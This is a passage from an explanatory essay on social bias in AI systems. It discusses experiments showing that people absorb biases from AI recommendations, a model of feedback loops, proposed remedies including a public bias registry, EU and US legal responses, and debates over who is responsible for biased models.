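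Some participants took an Implicit Association Test before they chose. The University of Washington (2025) announced that this reduced bias by 13 percent, though the evidence is weaker than that sounds. Taking the test first did change how much the job's status affected people's choices, but none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant.

### Learning a bias from a machine

*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) tested whether people who follow a biased recommendation keep that bias in their own later judgements.

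Fifty people glanced at groups of 12 faces and judged whether each group looked more sad or more happy on average. Half of the groups were sad, but the participants answered "sad" 53 percent of the time. An image-recognition network trained on their answers classified groups as sad 65 percent of the time. New participants answered "sad" 49.9 percent of the time before they interacted with the network. They then judged more groups, and after each judgment they saw the network's answer and could change their own. By the last of six blocks, 61 percent of their first answers were "sad", even though they gave these before seeing the network's answer for that group.

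Participants didn't become more biased when they saw other people's answers instead of the network's. This was partly because those answers were less biased and partly because participants believed they came from people. Those who saw the network's answers but thought they came from a person ended at 55 percent.

The network exaggerated the bias because the human answers were inconsistent. It showed a bias of exactly 3 points when trained on accurate labels with a 3-point bias added, but it answered "sad" every time when trained on random labels, 53 percent of which were "sad". The same effect appeared in the earlier example of the pictures of cooks.

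The last experiment used Stable Diffusion, which drew White men in 85 percent of its pictures of financial managers. Participants first chose which of six people was most likely to be a financial manager, and picked the White man 32.4 percent of the time. After seeing some of the generated pictures for a second and a half at a time, they picked him 38.2 percent of the time. A control group that saw abstract patterns hardly changed its choices.

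Someone could give that answer without thinking less of anyone if they took the pictures as information about the profession. But the information was wrong, and people may not realise how much of it they have absorbed. In a separate task with moving dots, a biased program influenced participants as much as an accurate one, but they believed the accurate one had influenced them more. Glickman and Sharot did not test how long these effects last.

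### Does the loop close?

Marin-Llobet and colleagues expect the bias to compound, because the next model could learn it again if people's altered decisions become training data. Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner (2026), in *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines*, describe a similar loop inside organisations, where staff treat recommendations as objective evidence and act on them, creating the records from which later systems learn.

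Experiments support most of this loop but not its final step. Glickman and Sharot followed a bias from people to a network and on to new people, but in their main experiments they did not train a second network on the new people's answers. Wilson and colleagues did not train a model on their participants' choices either. The final step is a fair assumption for a company that retrains its screening software on its own past decisions. It is less certain for general-purpose models, because hiring decisions mostly stay in private files, though text and pictures made with AI do reach the web.

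Even a closed loop need not make bias grow. Let h be the gap between groups in people's own decisions, m the gap in the model's recommendations, and a the weight people give to the model. The gap in their joint decisions is then

g = (1 − a)h + a m,

and the next model, trained on those decisions, has a gap of βg, where β is again the size of the model's gap for each point in its data. The table shows what happens if people's own gap is 10 points.

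| β | First model's gap | Eventual gap if a = 0.5 | Eventual gap if a = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 8 | 6.7 | 2.9 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 1.2 | 12 | 15 | grows every round |

A model that copies its data accurately leaves the bias unchanged. One that exaggerates the gap increases the bias, without limit if people rely on the model heavily enough, while one that understates the gap gradually reduces it. Developers could therefore weaken the loop by lowering β, even if reviewers kept deferring to the software. Consistent with this, Glickman and Sharot also found that people who worked with an accurate program became more accurate themselves. The calculation assumes that people's own gap stays at 10 points, but Glickman and Sharot's experiments suggest that it would move towards the model's, whether that is larger or smaller.

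A model could also keep a prejudice going after people have dropped it. If h is zero, β is 1 and a is 0.9, each round removes only a tenth of the remaining gap, so just over half of the original gap is left after six rounds.

### Remedies for a social cause

If bias comes from society, changing the model doesn't remove the cause. In the essay for APsA, Messina proposes that clinicians, policymakers, developers and users adopt the habit of "digital mentalization". Psychoanalysts use "mentalization" for the ability to understand behaviour, including one's own, as the result of mental states. Digital mentalization means interpreting a model's output in light of the human histories, decisions and feelings that shaped it, while remembering that the model has no mental states.

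The essay doesn't test this idea, and evidence from other work is mixed. Participants in Wilson and colleagues' study followed recommendations they thought were bad, so scepticism alone isn't enough. But people absorbed less of the network's bias when they thought a person had supplied the answers, so beliefs about a system matter. Researchers could test the idea by teaching it to half of a group of recruiters, then giving them all biased recommendations.

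A more direct remedy is to change the institution that makes the records. In the health-care case, a better target made the software fairer but did not make the hospitals' spending more equal. If they had spent equally, cost would have been a fairer measure of illness. The same reasoning applies to policing and arrest records. The argument is strong, but it was not tested in either case, because nobody reformed the institution and then retrained the model.

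Such a reform would also take time to reach the software. If a company trained on ten years of records, as Amazon did, then three years after it began to hire fairly, its data would still include seven years of old decisions. It would have to discard or correct those records, which is a technical repair.

Bano and Zowghi recommend involving the groups that a system affects. They reviewed reported AI incidents and found that almost half concerned diversity or inclusion, most prominently discrimination by race, gender and age. They traced the harms to unrepresentative training data and to neglect of inclusion during design and use. Their findings show that developers miss things, but don't establish that involving affected groups would have prevented the harm.

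The earlier study in which native speakers checked a corpus for African American Language is more encouraging. They caught imitations that the software had missed, though they hardly agreed on which texts reinforced stereotypes. So affected people can find faults without agreeing on the remedy, and a company that consults five of them may not learn what the wider group thinks.

The last option is not to use the system. Wilson and colleagues provide some support for this, because their participants treated the groups equally until they saw biased recommendations. But in the field experiment mentioned earlier, real employers favoured applicants with White-sounding names without using AI. Whether abandoning a system reduces bias depends on who would decide instead, so an employer would have to measure bias in both the system and those people.

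### A public register of biases

Marin-Llobet and colleagues start from the opposite idea, that models will stay in use and outsiders should track their biases. They propose a public registry of each AI model's biases. Independent auditors would fill it using a shared set of tests, updated in numbered versions so that results stay comparable. The tests would cover decisions as well as open statements, and go beyond race and gender to less discussed biases, such as judging character from the shape of a face. Auditors would also get access to copies of a model from successive training stages, and companies would keep old models available instead of retiring them.

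To give the registry force, they borrow four policies from other industries.

| Industry | Existing practice | Equivalent for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Home appliances | Energy standards that tighten over time | No new model may be more biased than the last |
| Medicines | Limits on use by vulnerable patients | No release for high-stakes uses if bias is high |
| Cars | A tax that rises with poor fuel economy | A tax based on bias and sales or usage |
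| Construction | Makers of faulty materials share liability with builders | Developers share liability with users, and more of it if they hid a bias |

The first and third depend on a single number, like a refrigerator's energy use, but social bias can't be reduced to one. In the résumé experiment of November 2026, the penalties for women in some occupations and men in others almost cancelled out. A tax based on the average penalty would have charged the developers nothing, while a tax based on the occupation with the largest penalty would depend on which occupations the auditors had chosen. A rule against any increase in bias would also give no clear answer if a new model did better on race but worse on caste.

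The second and fourth policies are easier to apply because they require judging only one use at a time. A regulator could bar a model from ranking job applicants if it failed a hiring test, regardless of how it behaved when writing stories. The registry would be worth having even without a tax, since researchers now test different models in different ways and often can't tell whether bias is rising. But developers might train their models to pass the listed tests, so auditors would have to keep some tests secret.

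Marin-Llobet and colleagues concede that their proposals may prove "laughably inadequate". Steven Lehr, a co-author, owns shares in a company that works on removing bias from machine learning models, though he and his colleagues declare that the company did not fund the commentary and does not expect to profit from it.

### Where the law looks for bias

Much of the duty under the European Union's AI Act concerns data. *Article 10* covers "high-risk" systems, which include hiring software. Providers, the companies that develop such systems or have them developed, must use data that are relevant, "sufficiently representative" and as free of errors as possible. They must also examine the data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and take steps to prevent those biases.

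This appears to write the data-fault account into law, and the article also requires providers to examine their design choices and their assumptions about what the data "are supposed to measure". The health-care software went wrong through an assumption of this kind. Providers must also consider the place and setting in which people will use the system, and pay special attention to outputs that influence later inputs, as in the feedback loop. Representativeness is the weakest requirement, because a perfectly representative record of an unfair labour market would satisfy it. Providers would have to catch that case through their duty to look for discrimination.

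To find out whether a system disadvantages an ethnic group, a company usually has to know people's ethnicity, and European data protection law restricts using this information. The original EU AI Act made an exception for providers of high-risk systems, which *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems* (van Bekkum, 2024) analyses. In 2026 the EU moved this exception to *Article 4a* of the Act and widened it. According to the preamble to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), bias can also result from the actions of deployers, the organisations that use a system. The exception therefore extends to them, and to developers and users of other AI systems, where the data are strictly necessary.

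These changes came into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley, but they also delayed the main duties. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, gives 2 December 2027 as the start date for the rules on high-risk uses such as hiring, and 2 August 2028 for those on AI built into regulated products. As of December 2026, Article 10 is law but does not yet bind anyone. According to the preamble, the permission to use sensitive data is meant to apply earlier, so that companies can prepare. The EU also softened companies' duty to ensure that their staff understand AI, and now asks them to take measures that support this understanding.

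American states have moved towards disclosure. In 2024 Colorado passed a law that would have required companies to prevent "algorithmic discrimination", whatever its cause, but it never took effect. On 14 May 2026 the governor signed a replacement, SB 26-189. DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) notes that the new law drops the duty to prevent discrimination. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) says it instead requires documentation and transparency, and gives people rights, when software "materially influences" an important decision about them.

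Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, reports that Colorado's law and California's rules on automated decisions both take effect on 1 January 2027. When the governor signed Colorado's law, a lawsuit by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, over the state's earlier law could still have delayed it. Colorado's attorney general has promised to focus at first on "egregious and intentional violations". Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, objects for the US Chamber of Commerce that such a promise isn't binding and leaves the terms undefined.

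The draft rules also call for meaningful human review. If reviewers behave like Wilson and colleagues' participants, a review could satisfy a regulator and still repeat the software's bias. Reading the application before seeing the recommendation would help, although Glickman and Sharot's participants gave their own answers first and still picked up the bias over time.

Federal policy has treated bias as something developers add. In July 2025 President Trump signed the executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which required agencies to buy only truth-seeking, ideologically neutral language models. It cited as a bad example a model that had changed the race or sex of popes and American founders. The order also objected to manipulating how models represent race and sex, so a picture generator set to draw equal numbers of male and female engineers might not qualify. The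 administration has also opposed state laws. A December 2025 executive order criticised Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination, and *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) describes a July 2026 federal proposal that singled out the same ban, although the state had already repealed it.

The same adjustment to a model can therefore count as removing bias under one rule and introducing it under another. The rules differ partly in where they place the cause of bias, but mostly in the standard they use to judge it. Colorado's first law compared outcomes between groups, while the executive order compared a model's output with the facts. Pictures of Black soldiers in Nazi uniforms would fail both standards if they also harmed someone's prospects, but the two standards lead to different results for the engineers.

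### "It only mirrors society"

In June 2020, PULSE, a program that sharpens blurred photographs of faces, turned a picture of Barack Obama into a picture of a White man. Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, wrote on Twitter that biased data was the cause. The program relied on a network that had learned mostly from pictures of White people, and he predicted that the same system trained on pictures from Senegal would make everyone look African. Timnit Gebru, who had co-written *Gender Shades* and worked at Google at the time, replied that the harms of machine learning can't be reduced to biased data. LeCun answered that he had not meant to blame data for everything. He also thought that engineers who release products have a greater duty to avoid bias than researchers who publish papers.

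LeCun's prediction about Senegal is a version of the test in which an experimenter changes the corpus, and it was probably right about PULSE. But it doesn't settle who was responsible, because somebody chose the training pictures. The design mattered too, since many different faces produce the same blurred image and PULSE showed one of them as if it were the answer. LeCun's distinction between research and products is also hard to maintain when companies build products on models that researchers have published.

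Responsibility for a biased model depends on what people knew and could have done, as well as on what caused the bias. The defence that a model "only mirrors society" is stronger than LeCun's, because nobody chose society, but it covers only the cause. A newspaper that prints a libel is not excused because it copied the words accurately. Similarly, the manufacturer of the health-care software did not cause the unequal spending, but it chose to predict spending when it could have predicted illness.

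People who hold the mirror view can also reject the excuse. Messina, for example, concludes that responsibility lies entirely with the people who build, deploy and use AI. The excuse has some force where a developer has no good alternative. No one at an AI company can raise a group's share of engineers from a fifth to half, and it would be unfair to blame them for that imbalance. But they still decide how it affects the model's scoring of applicants.

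*Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Sunstein, 2018) argues, more optimistically, that algorithms can make discrimination easier to prove and correct, provided that the law makes companies keep the necessary records. A manager who turns down a woman for a job can give a plausible reason, and may believe it. With an algorithm, people have to specify what it should predict and which data it should learn from, and a court can examine those choices and rerun the program with changed inputs. *Why AI bias may be easier to fix than humanity's*, a 2023 World Economic Forum opinion piece, likewise argues that people can more easily stop something they can measure.

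Much of the research on résumés supports the argument that bias is easier to find and correct in a model than in a person. Researchers routinely show a model the same application a thousand times under different names, which they could not do with a manager, and Karvonen and Marks went on to remove most of the gaps they found. The argument was made about simpler programs, and it fits language models less well. Chatbots aren't trained specifically to predict good employees, so there is no hiring target to inspect, and a chatbot's written reasoning may not mention race even when a change of name changes its decision. Outsiders can still test its behaviour if they can get access to the system as the employer has set it up.

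Responsibility is often hard to assign in that set-up. Yasseri and colleagues distribute it across designers, organisations, regulators and users, which is realistic but lets each of them blame the others. Aylin Caliskan, a co-author of the recruiting experiment, says in the University of Washington's announcement that she doesn't want "to place all the responsibility on people using AI", because the scientists who build the systems know the risks. Bano and Zowghi report that the software company Workday is defending a lawsuit in the United States alleging that its screening tools disadvantaged applicants by age, disability and race, which Workday denies. The employers made the hires, but the software may have narrowed the range of applicants they could choose from.

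Contracts can shift liability costs from one company to another, but according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026), Colorado's new law voids clauses that protect a party from paying for its own discriminatory use of automated decisions. This resembles shared liability in the building trade and gives both the vendor and the employer a reason to test for bias.

The developer and the employer can each find problems that the other can't. Mistral Small's racial gap, for example, grew several times larger when the prompt included realistic details about the employer. The developer could have discovered that such details affected the model, but only the employer knew which ones it would use. The employer could have tested its own prompt on matched résumés before using it on real applicants. An applicant sees only one decision and can't run that test, so any claim of discrimination depends on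 records that the two companies keep.
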